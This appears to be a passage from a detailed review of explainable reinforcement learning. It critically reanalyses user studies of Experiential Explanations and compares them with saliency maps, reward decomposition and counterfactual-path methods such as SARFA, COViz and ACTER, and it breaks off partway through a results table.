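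Gyevnar and Towers are more critical of ratings, and complain that researchers often declare an explanation successful based on high ratings alone. Ratings also vary with the wording of the questions and with who answers them. They suggest having participants predict the agent's next sub-goal or overall goal, as well as its next action.

Next-action prediction is easy to score, but participants can often guess the answer, and one action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds. The explanation also can't state the agent's next action, because participants could then repeat it without understanding the agent. Questions about sub-goals avoid that problem, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the answers by hand.

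Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect ratings, mainly to compare them with performance. A user who is confident and wrong may be worse off than one who never saw an explanation, and in Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pacman study the ratings did not correspond to accuracy. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend that every study include a group without explanations, to show how well people do by guessing or watching. Both studies of Experiential Explanations included such a group.

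### Up or down in MiniGrid

For the MiniGrid study, Alabdulkarim and colleagues recruited 81 people online, aged 21 to 71, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Each person saw three rooms in turn, with a red triangle as the agent. Participants knew that some of the coloured shapes carried a penalty but not which ones. In each room, they predicted whether the agent would go up or down.

The researchers rigged the first room so that every participant's prediction was wrong. After a participant picked a direction, the program chose the dangerous shape so that the agent went the other way. This put every participant in the same position as the person watching the stairs robot. The same shape stayed dangerous in the second and third rooms, and only the predictions in those two rooms counted.

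After each prediction, participants wrote down their reason and saw the agent's route. What they saw next depended on their group:

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | A sentence stating, for example, that the path down goes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer, with both paths on a map |
| Q-values | The average Q-value along each path, for example 9.85 for up and 9.69 for down, with both paths on a map |
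| Value heatmap | A map coloured by the highest Q-value at each position |
| No explanation | Nothing more |

Q-values this close to 10 are inconsistent with the journal version's goal reward, which is always less than 1, but they fit an earlier description of the task by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, in which the goal was worth up to 10.

An explanation came only after the prediction for its room, so participants had to carry over what they had learned from one room to the next. These are the results, with the head counts that the published percentages imply:

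| Group | Second room right | Third room right | Both right | People with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% | 18 of 21 |
| Q-values | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% | 14 of 21 |
| Value heatmap | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% | 12 of 19 |
| No explanation | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 11 of 20 |

Tossing a coin would get both rooms right 25% of the time, so the 55% achieved without an explanation suggests that people learned a good deal just by watching which shapes the triangle avoided.

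Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that Experiential Explanations did significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than Q-values or heatmaps. For the significant result, they print a χ² of 4.404 with three degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The printed degrees of freedom are probably a mistake, because a comparison of two groups has one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, also gives 0.04 on the head counts.

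The same test gives p-values of 0.15 for the comparison with heatmaps and 0.28 for the comparison with Q-values. The significant result would have missed the threshold if just one of the 18 successful participants had made a mistake. The study is also too small to rule out a real advantage over Q-values, and the gap of 19 percentage points would matter a great deal if it held up in a larger sample.

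### What the MiniGrid participants thought

Participants then rated seven statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale. Experiential Explanations had the highest average for every statement except the one about trust. Four of the differences were significant:

| Statement | Experiential Explanation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how the agent navigates | 4.38 | Q-values 3.28, heatmap 3.00 |
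| The explanations are satisfying | 3.71 | Heatmap 2.63 |
| The explanations seem complete | 3.62 | Heatmap 2.42 |

Only the rating for understanding separated Experiential Explanations from Q-values. The differences in detail, usefulness and accuracy were not significant.

For accuracy, participants rated the statement that the explanations "show me how accurate the agent is", so a high score would mean that they felt able to judge the agent, not that they thought the explanation was correct. For trust, they rated whether the explanations let them judge when to trust the agent and when not to. Someone could disagree with this and still trust the agent completely. Hoffman and colleagues have a separate scale for trust itself, but they intend it for people with considerable experience of a system, and these participants had spent about ten minutes with the agent.

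Alabdulkarim and colleagues also had participants comment in their own words, and three of the researchers sorted the comments by theme. On usefulness, the difference between the groups was large:

| Group | Useful | Unclear | Not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Q-values | 48% | 14% | 38% |
| Value heatmap | 32% | 32% | 37% |

The paper describes Experiential Explanations as 9 times more likely to be found useful than heatmaps and 4 times more likely than Q-values, but these figures are ratios of odds (useful comments divided by all other comments). People called Experiential Explanations useful 2.6 times as often as heatmaps and 1.7 times as often as Q-values, which is still a clear advantage.

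Among comments about the form of an explanation, 40% from the heatmap group and 29% from the Q-value group were complaints that it was hard to understand. Nobody in the Experiential Explanations group made this complaint, though about a fifth of that group's comments on form were requests for more information. One participant wanted to know "what makes the purple circles feel safer than the blue squares". The template doesn't answer this, because it labels the blue squares as dangerous without mentioning that the agent loses a point and the episode ends if it touches one.

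The researchers also checked whether participants' reasons for their predictions used the same kinds of information as the explanations they had seen. In the Experiential Explanation group, 71% did, compared with 28% for Q-values and 21% for heatmaps. This comparison somewhat favours Experiential Explanations, because they mention both objects and rewards, while the other two contain only rewards. People tend to talk about shapes and colours anyway, and objects were the second most common kind of reason even in the group without explanations.

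Using the content did not clearly improve predictions within the group. Of the people who reasoned with it, 84.6% got both rooms right, compared with 85.7% of the whole group. But only three people failed, so the study could hardly have detected a difference.

Readers of Experiential Explanations were four times less likely to base a prediction on the agent's earlier behaviour. They trusted the explanation instead, which is efficient if it is right, but if it is wrong, they are ignoring evidence that could have shown them the error.

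### Tables that look like parrots

Prior knowledge was a bigger threat to the experiment in Crafter. Many people know Minecraft, and even those who don't can guess that a player wants diamonds and should avoid zombies. So Alabdulkarim and colleagues replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones. Tables looked like parrots, zombies like ducks, coal like lizards and the diamond like an electric torch.

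The study had 96 participants in three groups of 32. One group read local Experiential Explanations. Another read the agent's values for the two options, such as 6.99 for the sparse forest and 5.59 for the dense forest. The third saw only what the agent had done. There was no heatmap group because the agent may cross the same square several times in an episode while pursuing different tasks, and a single colour could not represent the square's value each time.

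Each participant first saw one of four decision points and predicted which of two options the agent, Jade, would take. They then saw the correct answer, along with an explanation if they were given one. At a later decision point, they predicted either what Jade would do next or which option it would avoid.

| Group | First prediction | Prediction after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 40.6% (13 of 32) | 71.9% (23 of 32) |
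| Agent values | 28.1% (9 of 32) | 28.1% (9 of 32) |
| No explanation | 37.5% (12 of 32) | 34.4% (11 of 32) |

This evidence is much stronger than the MiniGrid result. The groups differ significantly (χ² = 13.327, two degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.001), and people given Experiential Explanations did better than those given an alternative explanation or none. The paper's odds ratio of 2.55 seems to understate the effect. It matches the odds of a right answer in the Experiential Explanation group alone (23 to 9). Dividing those odds by the odds in the group without explanations (11 to 21) gives a ratio of about 4.9.

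The question changed, however, so the rise from 40.6% to 71.9% doesn't measure improvement on the same task. The more meaningful comparison is between groups on the later question. The first question may also have been misleading, since only 34 of the 96 participants got it right, when guessing at random between the two options would have produced about 48. Some of the new pictures used to disguise the familiar meanings may have suggested wrong ones.

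Seeing the agent's values didn't help people predict its actions, and they did slightly worse than people given no explanation, as Alabdulkarim and colleagues' original complaint about Q-values would suggest. The two values confirm which forest Jade prefers, but they don't help predict what she will do once she has the wood.

Participants then returned to the first decision point. For each of the two options, they received a list of the factors affecting the agent and ranked them by importance. The researchers scored each answer by squaring each factor's distance from its correct place and adding up the squares. In a list of three, swapping two neighbours scores 2 and reversing the list scores 8.

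| Group | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 1.19 | 2.27 |
| Agent values | 3.09 | 2.89 |
| No explanation | 3.63 | 2.91 |

Putting three factors in a random order would give an average error of 4. If most lists had three factors, as in the published example, the group without explanations did about as well as random guessing.

In Crafter, the satisfaction survey found only one significant difference, for "sufficient detail". Alabdulkarim and colleagues state that Experiential Explanations again had the most favourable averages except on trust. The difference in detail is hard to interpret because they report that participants found Experiential Explanations more detailed than agent values, yet the printed averages are 3.33 and 4.06 respectively. If 5 means strong agreement, participants found Experiential Explanations less detailed.

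The order of the answer columns may be the reason. The survey that Alabdulkarim and colleagues reproduce for the MiniGrid study has "Strongly agree" in the leftmost column. If the software numbered the columns from left to right, 1 would mean strong agreement and a lower average would be better. But the Crafter survey was identical, and in the MiniGrid results a higher average is better. Either the researchers coded the two studies differently or one of the figures is wrong.

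### What counted as a right answer

In the Crafter prediction task, the correct option was the one related to the influence with the highest value, so the influence predictors helped define the right answers to a test of explanations built from those same predictors. Suppose a participant has read that the dense forest would mean "avoiding dangerous zombies" and is then asked what Jade will avoid. The natural answer is zombies, which would count as correct if their influence was the highest, whether or not zombies affected Jade's route. The test therefore shows that people can apply what they have read to a new situation, but not that what they read was true of the agent.

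The researchers could have separated these by including some decision points where the agent's behaviour did not match the highest influence, and scoring predictions only by what the agent did. Readers who trusted the explanation would then have done badly on those questions, and their scores would have shown how much unfaithful explanations harm a user's predictions. In Crafter, a rule that added up the influences failed to match the agent's action about a quarter of the time, so there should have been plenty of such cases.

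The ordering task has a more obvious problem. It covered the first decision point, and one group had just read an explanation of that decision made up largely of the factors to be ordered. The other groups had never seen those factors linked to Jade's choice. A participant who remembered "building a table, building a stone pickaxe, and getting stones" could put three items in order without knowing how the agent worked. The difference in errors shows that people read and remembered the explanation, which is worth checking, but it doesn't show that they understood the agent.

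The MiniGrid test is less open to this problem, because the later rooms differed from the explained one and participants were scored on which way the agent went. But predicting the agent's path still depended on knowing which shape was dangerous, and only the Experiential Explanation named it. The Q-value group saw two numbers that differed by less than 2%. The warning about blue obstacles came from text the designer had attached to the reward, so a program could have printed "Blue shapes are dangerous for this agent" without training an influence predictor. The study had no group that read such a sentence. If such a group had matched the result of 18 out of 21, the benefit would have come from the designer's label.

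This objection is less serious in Crafter, which has fifteen sources of reward. Only a few matter at a given moment, and a list of all fifteen labels would have left participants to pick those out themselves. The influence predictors at least make that selection. It isn't known whether people would have done worse with a simpler selection, such as the next three rewards that the simulated agent actually collected on each path. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' simulator already produces both paths, so this comparison would have taken little extra work.

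### The reply from the participants' reasons

Alabdulkarim and colleagues address the concern that the Crafter explanations gave the answers away. They coded the reasons behind participants' answers and found that the Experiential Explanation group relied only on the explanation in 41 of 96 answers (42.7%). In most of the others, participants combined it with something else, such as the pictures or their own knowledge. The researchers take this as confirmation that the experiment was valid, because participants would have had no reason to use anything else if the explanation had contained the answers.

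The argument is somewhat convincing for the prediction task. Nine of the 32 participants still got the later question wrong, and those who got it right had to connect a sentence about one forest with a different scene. The argument is much weaker for the ordering task. Many participants also drew on other ideas, but people don't always use an answer that is in front of them, so this doesn't show that the answer wasn't there.

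The researchers also report that 13 of 26 participants in the Experiential Explanation group got both the prediction and the ordering right, and that nobody in the other groups did. Their other figures imply that the group had 32 participants, which would make the share 41% instead of half. The zero in the other groups is striking either way, but getting both right required ranking factors that only the Experiential Explanation group had read about.

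### Right answers and evil robot ducks

The Crafter participants' comments are in some ways more informative than their scores. One reader of Experiential Explanations felt that they made Jade's thought process clear, "including her priorities". Another said they described what Jade was doing, "but not necessarily why". A third answered every question correctly but complained that Jade's motivation made no sense without knowing her goal. A participant who received no explanation and answered no questions correctly made nearly the same complaint about the lack of context and logic.

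The participant with the perfect score resembles the people in the industrial-process experiment, who performed well without understanding. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that such requests for more information are not a shortcoming of their method, since the group predicted well and the explanations already contained everything the influence predictors could provide. They suggest that people in complex environments also need to know the rules of the game and the agent's goals and strategy, which other kinds of explanation could provide. This fairly describes what the participants lacked. But the explanation was meant to answer a "why" question, and it has not done so for a reader who still cannot see the agent's motivation. In Jade's case, the missing fact was that her goal was the diamond, which a local explanation of where she fetched wood could not include.

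Participants made up stories to explain what they saw. One decided that the grey ducks were "evil robot ducks", several thought that Jade, the agent, wanted a pet lizard or crab, and another imagined that she was escaping from a cave. Alabdulkarim and colleagues see possibilities for games and storytelling, but they recognise that it would be undesirable for a doctor to invent reasons for a program's medical advice, or for a customer to invent reasons for a rejected loan. Giving the agent a woman's name in every group may have encouraged the storytelling, and disguising the game certainly did. People looking at ordinary trees and zombies would probably invent less. They would also find it easier to guess the agent's goals without an explanation, so in the undisguised game Experiential Explanations could beat no explanation by less than the 37 percentage points found here.

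### The abstract compared with the results

In the abstract of the journal version, Alabdulkarim and colleagues write that people who read Experiential Explanations were better able to guess what an agent would do than people who saw other standard types of explanation. They add that participants found the explanations more understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and accurate. The significant results support only part of this:

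| Claim | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions than with no explanation | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| Better predictions than with other explanations | Not significant | Yes, compared with agent values |
| More understandable | Yes | Not significant |
| More satisfying | Compared with heatmaps only | Not significant |
| More complete | Compared with heatmaps only | Not significant |
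| More useful | In written comments, but not in ratings | Not significant |
| More accurate | Not significant | Not significant |

Most of the averages favoured Experiential Explanations, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a difference. But the claim about accuracy rests on averages alone, and readers of the abstract are likely to think people judged the explanations to be correct, when nobody asked them whether they were.

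The studies also compared fewer kinds of explanation than the phrase "other standard types of explanation" suggests. The alternatives were a pair of Q-values, a heatmap and a pair of state values, all of which show only totals. Only Experiential Explanations split the expected reward by source. No group received a saliency map or a reward decomposition, although Septon and colleagues had already found that lay people could read reward decompositions. The results therefore support the general idea of telling people about the sources of an agent's reward, but they cannot show that influence predictors do this better than a reward decomposition with bars labelled "goal" and "blue obstacles".

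Neither study tested whether people could use an explanation to change what an agent does, although the stairs robot's user was supposed to be able to block the stairs. MiniGrid would suit Gyevnar and Towers' task, in which people choose a change that would alter the agent's action. After the rigged first room, participants could have placed one gate where they thought it would make the agent take the route they had expected.

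## How do these explanations compare with saliency maps?

A saliency map is a picture of an agent's input that highlights the parts with the most effect on its next action. These maps are the most common kind of explanation for agents that work from images, according to *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021). For the robot at the fork, a map might highlight the stairs, while an Experiential Explanation would state that the short route passes close to a place where the robot could fall.

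### Blurring one patch at a time

Researchers make saliency maps in three main ways. Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the network's output. Propagation methods trace the output back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels that contributed to it. Perturbation methods damage part of the picture, run the agent again and measure how its output changes. Perturbation methods need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they work on any agent a researcher can run.

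Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used perturbation on actor-critic agents that played Atari video games. Their program blurs a small area of the current frame and leaves the rest sharp. In the game Pong, blurring the ball makes the agent less certain where the ball is. The saliency of that spot is

S = ½ × ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and π is the list of scores from which the actor computes its action probabilities. The program repeats the calculation at points five pixels apart and colours the frame blue where S is large. A second map, in red, shows the effect of the same blurs on the critic's value.

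Another method, by Iyer and colleagues, covers whole objects. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it finds them by matching parts of the picture to templates. The saliency of an object is the amount by which the chosen action's Q-value falls when the program hides it:

S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

where â is the chosen action and s′ is the altered state.

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue that both methods highlight too much. In their example, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap its opponent's rook and queen. Stockfish's own queen has no part in the trap, but both methods highlight it because removing it changes the value of every possible move.

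### Keeping only what is specific to the action

Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a

It then alters one feature and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If removing the queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares don't change, and Δp is 0.

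The next step checks whether the alteration mainly affects the other actions. SARFA calculates shares among those actions alone, before and after the change, and measures the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The final score combines the two steps in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

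K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The fork with the slippery square shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose that the robot sees the whole floor, and that its network gives correct Q-values even for a picture with something erased:

| Picture | Long route's Q-value | Short route's Q-value | Fall in the long route's Q-value | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.590 | 0.403 | | |
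| Stairs erased | 0.590 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Goal erased | 0 | −0.180 | 0.590 | 0.004 |

Iyer and colleagues' formula highlights the goal and gives the stairs no saliency, because the stairs do not affect the value of the route the robot took. SARFA highlights the stairs. Erasing them lowers the long route's share from 0.547 to 0.465, so Δp is 0.081.

That looks like the answer the user wanted, but SARFA produces it partly because the robot has only two options. With a single alternative, the shares among "the other actions" cannot change, so K is always 1. If the robot could also wait, erasing the stairs would change the balance between waiting and the short route, so K would drop below 1 and dim the stairs on the map. Puri and colleagues intend this effect. In their chess example, removing a certain pawn would improve a bishop move that Stockfish didn't make, and they want the map to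 leave that pawn dark because it doesn't bear on the move Stockfish did make. But the pawn is the answer for someone who asks why Stockfish didn't make that bishop move. SARFA is designed to explain the chosen action, whereas an Experiential Explanation starts from the particular alternative the user had in mind.

SARFA's scores also depend on the units of reward. If the designer multiplied every reward at the fork by ten, the robot would make the same choices, but the score for the stairs would rise from 0.15 to 0.80. Brightness is therefore comparable between two spots on one map, but not between maps from different agents.

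Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces. Its maps matched the players' marks better than maps from the two older methods did. Huber and colleagues point out that such a test measures agreement with human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's.

In a separate study, forty chess players tried to solve puzzles with or without a saliency map of the correct move. They solved 72.4% with SARFA maps, 56.7% with no map and 40.8% with Greydanus and colleagues' maps. The printed figure for Iyer and colleagues' maps is 24.6%, but the text describes those maps as slightly better than no map, so one of the two must be wrong. The SARFA result shows that a focused map makes a good hint, but not that the players understood the program any better.

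### Where in the picture, and which reward

A saliency map can show which parts of the input matter to the agent's choice, but not which future reward makes them matter. If the map highlights a staircase, for example, the robot may be avoiding a fall, or it may have learned to throw itself down the stairs. An Experiential Explanation avoids this ambiguity by using the designer's label for the reward source.

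A saliency map also cannot show the reasons against an action. A feature that counts against the chosen action has a negative Δp, which falls outside the range of 0 to 1 that Puri and colleagues define for saliency. The reward differences of Juozapaitis and colleagues would show a reason against the action as a bar pointing in the opposite direction from the reasons for it.

Puri and colleagues list three further limits of SARFA. It only removes features, so it cannot reveal that an empty square mattered. Some removals produce impossible positions, such as a chessboard without a king. SARFA also tests one feature at a time, so it can miss two causes when either alone would be enough.

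Huber and colleagues describe a problem specific to agents that use Q-values. A Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is, so a saliency map based on it can highlight what makes the situation promising and miss what favours one action over another. They therefore test separately how well a map captures each. They start with a completely hidden picture, uncover about 1.2% of the pixels at a time in the order the map ranks them, and record how quickly the agent's original output returns. The methods they compared performed quite differently on the two tests.

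They also replaced the agent's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. Greydanus and colleagues' maps depended less on the output layer than maps from a simpler method that blacks out parts of the picture. So a map can be unfaithful to the agent even though it comes from running it. But a good map, unlike an influence predictor, would change if someone altered the agent's network.

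### The MiniGrid heatmap was something else

The value heatmap in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' MiniGrid study shows how valuable it is for the agent to stand on each square. It is easy to mistake for a saliency map, but a program makes the heatmap by moving the agent around an unchanged room, whereas it makes a saliency map by changing what the agent sees while the agent stays in place. A square beside the goal is bright on the heatmap even if the agent's next move does not depend on that square. The study therefore provides no evidence about saliency maps.

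No published experiment seems to compare Experiential Explanations directly with saliency maps, though the MiniGrid task would suit one. A map highlighting the blue squares as the agent turned away from them might have given participants the same clue as the sentence about "dangerous blue obstacles". But Alabdulkarim and colleagues gave their agent a limited field of view, so a map of its first move could not show a danger further along the route, whereas an Experiential Explanation can mention one.

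### Maps, bars, both or neither

The nearest comparison is a 2019 study by Anderson and colleagues, which tested saliency maps alongside reward-decomposition bars. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent play a small strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw maps, another saw bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Anderson and colleagues do not give the group sizes in their text, but an even split would make 31 each, and the statistics for their main comparison imply 61 people in the "both" and "neither" groups combined.

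The maps were more detailed than usual. The program altered meaningful properties of the game, for example by turning a friendly object into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%, and it made a separate map for each bar. A map could show which objects affected the agent's expected reward from, say, destroying enemy forts. Researchers could make a similar map for an influence predictor by blurring parts of the picture and recording how the stairs value changes. That map would show what the predictor depends on, which may not be what the agent depends on.

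After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers graded the descriptions:

| Comparison of description scores | p-value | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 | Both |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 0.012 | With bars |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 0.086 | With maps, but not significantly |

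These figures are slightly better for bars than for maps, but Anderson and colleagues report no test directly comparing the bars-only and maps-only groups. Participants also seem to have learned different things from bars and maps. Of the 46 who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps.

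No group was best overall at predicting the agent's next target, and no group improved over the session. At one decision point where the agent's own health was crucial, everyone in the bars-only group was wrong. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both explanations complained of having too much to consider, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Combining saliency maps with reward sources may help people describe an agent but slow them down when they have to predict what it will do.

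### Naming Ms. Pacman's goal

A more recent study by Towers and colleagues (2025) tested SARFA itself. Its four Ms. Pacman agents included the one rewarded for surviving and the one rewarded for losing a life. The third earned a point for each dot it ate, and the fourth earned points for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make vulnerable. One hundred participants each saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions on each. Each question asked them to pick the agent's goal from the four possibilities, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

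| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With SARFA maps, 67 people got at least one answer right and five got three or more. Random guessing would produce about 68 and five.

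The wrong answers were unevenly spread, though, and the most common answer for every goal was wrong. People mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that ate pills and ghosts, and mistook the pill-and-ghost agent for the one trying to survive. They most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots (37 of 100 answers). Towers and colleagues suggest that a map works only if the features people consider important for a goal match those the network relies on. The map also doesn't show the reward, so a highlighted ghost could be something to hunt, escape or run into.

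Forecasts of reward helped mainly with one agent. In 50.5% of cases, participants correctly identified the agent trying to lose a life, because only its forecast had minus signs. Accuracy averaged about 30% on the other three goals. To tell those apart, participants had to connect the size and timing of the rewards with each goal's rules. The forecast showed the amounts but not their sources, so someone who saw a series of +1s still had to work out whether they came from dots or ghosts.

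An explanation that named a reward source, such as "eating dots", would have spoiled the test by revealing the agent's goal to participants. Towers and colleagues cite Experiential Explanations but did not test them, and their results support naming reward sources only indirectly.

The test also put SARFA at a disadvantage, because SARFA explains a single action rather than long-term goals. The description of the next action had the same disadvantage and did little better than chance. The 22.5% result is therefore limited evidence about maps in general, but it is a reason for caution about inferring an agent's goals from what it responds to.

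Participants' ratings of difficulty and confidence mostly did not match their accuracy. They rated the reward forecasts as the hardest to understand, but had the second-highest accuracy when using them. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers based on SARFA maps, and about 24% of those answers were right. When they used descriptions of the next action, their very confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time. Accuracy clearly tended to rise with confidence only for the videos.

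### Moving the tunnel

Researchers can misread saliency maps too. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 saliency-based claims about agents. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 had further experimental evidence. Some of the claims could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

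They then tested three claims of their own by changing the game itself and making new maps. Blurring pixels, by contrast, can produce an image that would never appear in the game.

The first claim came from Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and a map showed high saliency around the gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the high saliency should have followed the gap when the bricks moved sideways. Instead, the saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The pattern did not persist when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the whole scene.

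The other two claims came from Amidar, a maze game. The saliency maps often showed the score as brightly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random values. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The last claim came from noticing that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

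Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for exploring an agent but cannot explain it without other evidence, though their results count against maps in different ways. In Amidar, changing the score harmed the agent's play, so the maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it. The Breakout test measured the tunnel's brightness on the map, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may have learned to use tunnels only on one side. The enemies result is the clearest reason for caution, because the maps barely showed the pattern people thought they saw.

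### Finding what the agent should ignore

Saliency maps are most useful when an agent relies on something it should ignore. Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame. The pixels encoded a strong agent's most likely move, so a new agent could learn to choose moves from them without learning the game. They report that saliency maps helped non-experts recognise when an agent was doing well for the wrong reasons.

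Their interpretation of an ordinary Pong agent is less well supported. Just before the agent's winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle but not the ball, and they concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that beat one predictable opponent. But their method blurs only the current frame, and this agent had a memory of earlier frames, so it may have predicted the ball's path from those.

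*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) pairs saliency maps with the kind of test that Atrey and colleagues recommend. The researchers add up the saliency of the pixels in each object, average it over 50 frames and track each object's share through training. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency for two types of agent that learn Q-values, including DQN, and about 20% for two actor-critic types, including PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-value agents failed almost completely at some stages of training, while the actor-critic agents played as before. Changing the colour of the score and a wall affected none of the agents. One of the Q-value types scored about as well as the actor-critic types in the normal game, so those scores would not have revealed its weakness.

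This result is also more robust than one based on a single striking picture, because it held with three other ways of calculating saliency and the researchers trained ten agents of each type. They did not test whether ordinary people could read the profiles. Someone also has to label the objects in advance, and relations such as the distance between a ball and a paddle are harder to label.

Influence predictors would have missed the problems with the bricks and the hint pixels, because neither the colour of a brick nor the hint pixels give any reward. However accurate the predictors were, an Experiential Explanation could only include the reward sources on the designer's list.

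Beylier and colleagues' experiments with Pong show what each kind of explanation leaves out. They added a second ball that gave no reward in one version of the game and rewarded the agent for hitting it in another. The second ball took a share of the saliency in both versions, and when the researchers let agents go for only one ball at a time, even those that had never earned anything from the second ball sometimes went for it. A saliency map would show a user that the second ball affected the agent, but not whether it was worth anything. A list of reward sources would show that the ball was worthless in the no-reward version, but not that the agent was chasing it.

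## How do they compare with other answers to a counterfactual question?

A saliency map shows what affected the action the robot took, but not what a different action would have led to. Like Experiential Explanations, other methods start from the alternative action. Some show how it would have turned out, some show a changed situation in which the agent would have chosen it, and some show the chain of causes that connects an action to a reward.

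### Two cars on one road

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz in Septon and colleagues' Highway simulation. COViz shows the outcome of the agent's second-best action beside the outcome of the action it took. It simulates the alternative path for seven steps, then rewinds and continues the real drive. The viewer sees the agent's green car and a red outline that moves away from it along the alternative path.

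The program searched 200 drives by each agent and selected the pairs of paths whose end points differed most in value. Amitai and colleagues also tried picking the moments when the agent's Q-values for different actions were furthest apart. But the agents then returned to their original path so quickly that the two paths looked almost identical. The stairs robot had the same problem when it turned back after one forced step.

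COViz needs the agent's values and a simulator that the program can rewind, but it doesn't need a list of reward sources. The viewer therefore has to infer the agent's priorities from the two paths. To show the reasons for the agent's choices, Amitai and colleagues also paired COViz with reward-decomposition bars. In their first study, 115 people each received one kind of explanation for three agents with different priorities. They had to say which of two rewards, such as speed or changing lanes, had higher priority for an agent. In the second study, 49 people each used COViz, the bars and the combination, with a different agent for each.

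| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001), while COViz and the bars did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues describe both single explanations as better than guessing. Because the scores were 40% to 48%, that can only be right if the questions offered more than two answers, for example by including "indifferent", as Septon and colleagues had.

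An Experiential Explanation also combines two paths with sources of reward, so these results offer it some indirect support. However, the size of the gain is hard to interpret because people with the combination saw bars for both actions, while people with bars alone saw them only for the action the agent chose. Some of the improvement may have come from the second set of bars. The combination was also unpopular in the second study, where 53% of participants ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz first.

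After a failure, a user may want to see an alternative that would have worked. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for a sequence of actions similar to the agent's own that avoids the failure. It favours small changes to a few recent actions, and tests each candidate under different random conditions. For example, if a car crashed while another vehicle blocked the lane to its left, the search might find that the agent could have avoided the crash by moving right. This shows the user how to prevent the crash, but not why the agent stayed in its lane.

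*TalkToAgent* extends the comparison to whole policies. If a user asks how a simple on-off controller would have done in the agent's place, a language model writes that controller as a program. The system can then compare the controller's results with the agent's, including the expected reward from each source.

### Starting from an unfamiliar room

Someone who has only seen an agent in familiar surroundings may want to know what it would do elsewhere. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) pause the agent at a random moment and let a second policy, the explorer, steer it somewhere unusual. The agent then takes over again, and the user watches what it does. Because the explorer uses only ordinary moves, the agent could reach all of these starting points itself, which placing it at random would not guarantee.

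Frost and colleagues trained an agent that always started in the same room of a four-room grid during training and typically failed when it later started in a different one. Participants watched ten clips of the agent, then saw it in a new room and picked its real behaviour from three videos. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Each group had ten people.

| Clips shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
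| Agent starting from unfamiliar places | 36.4% |
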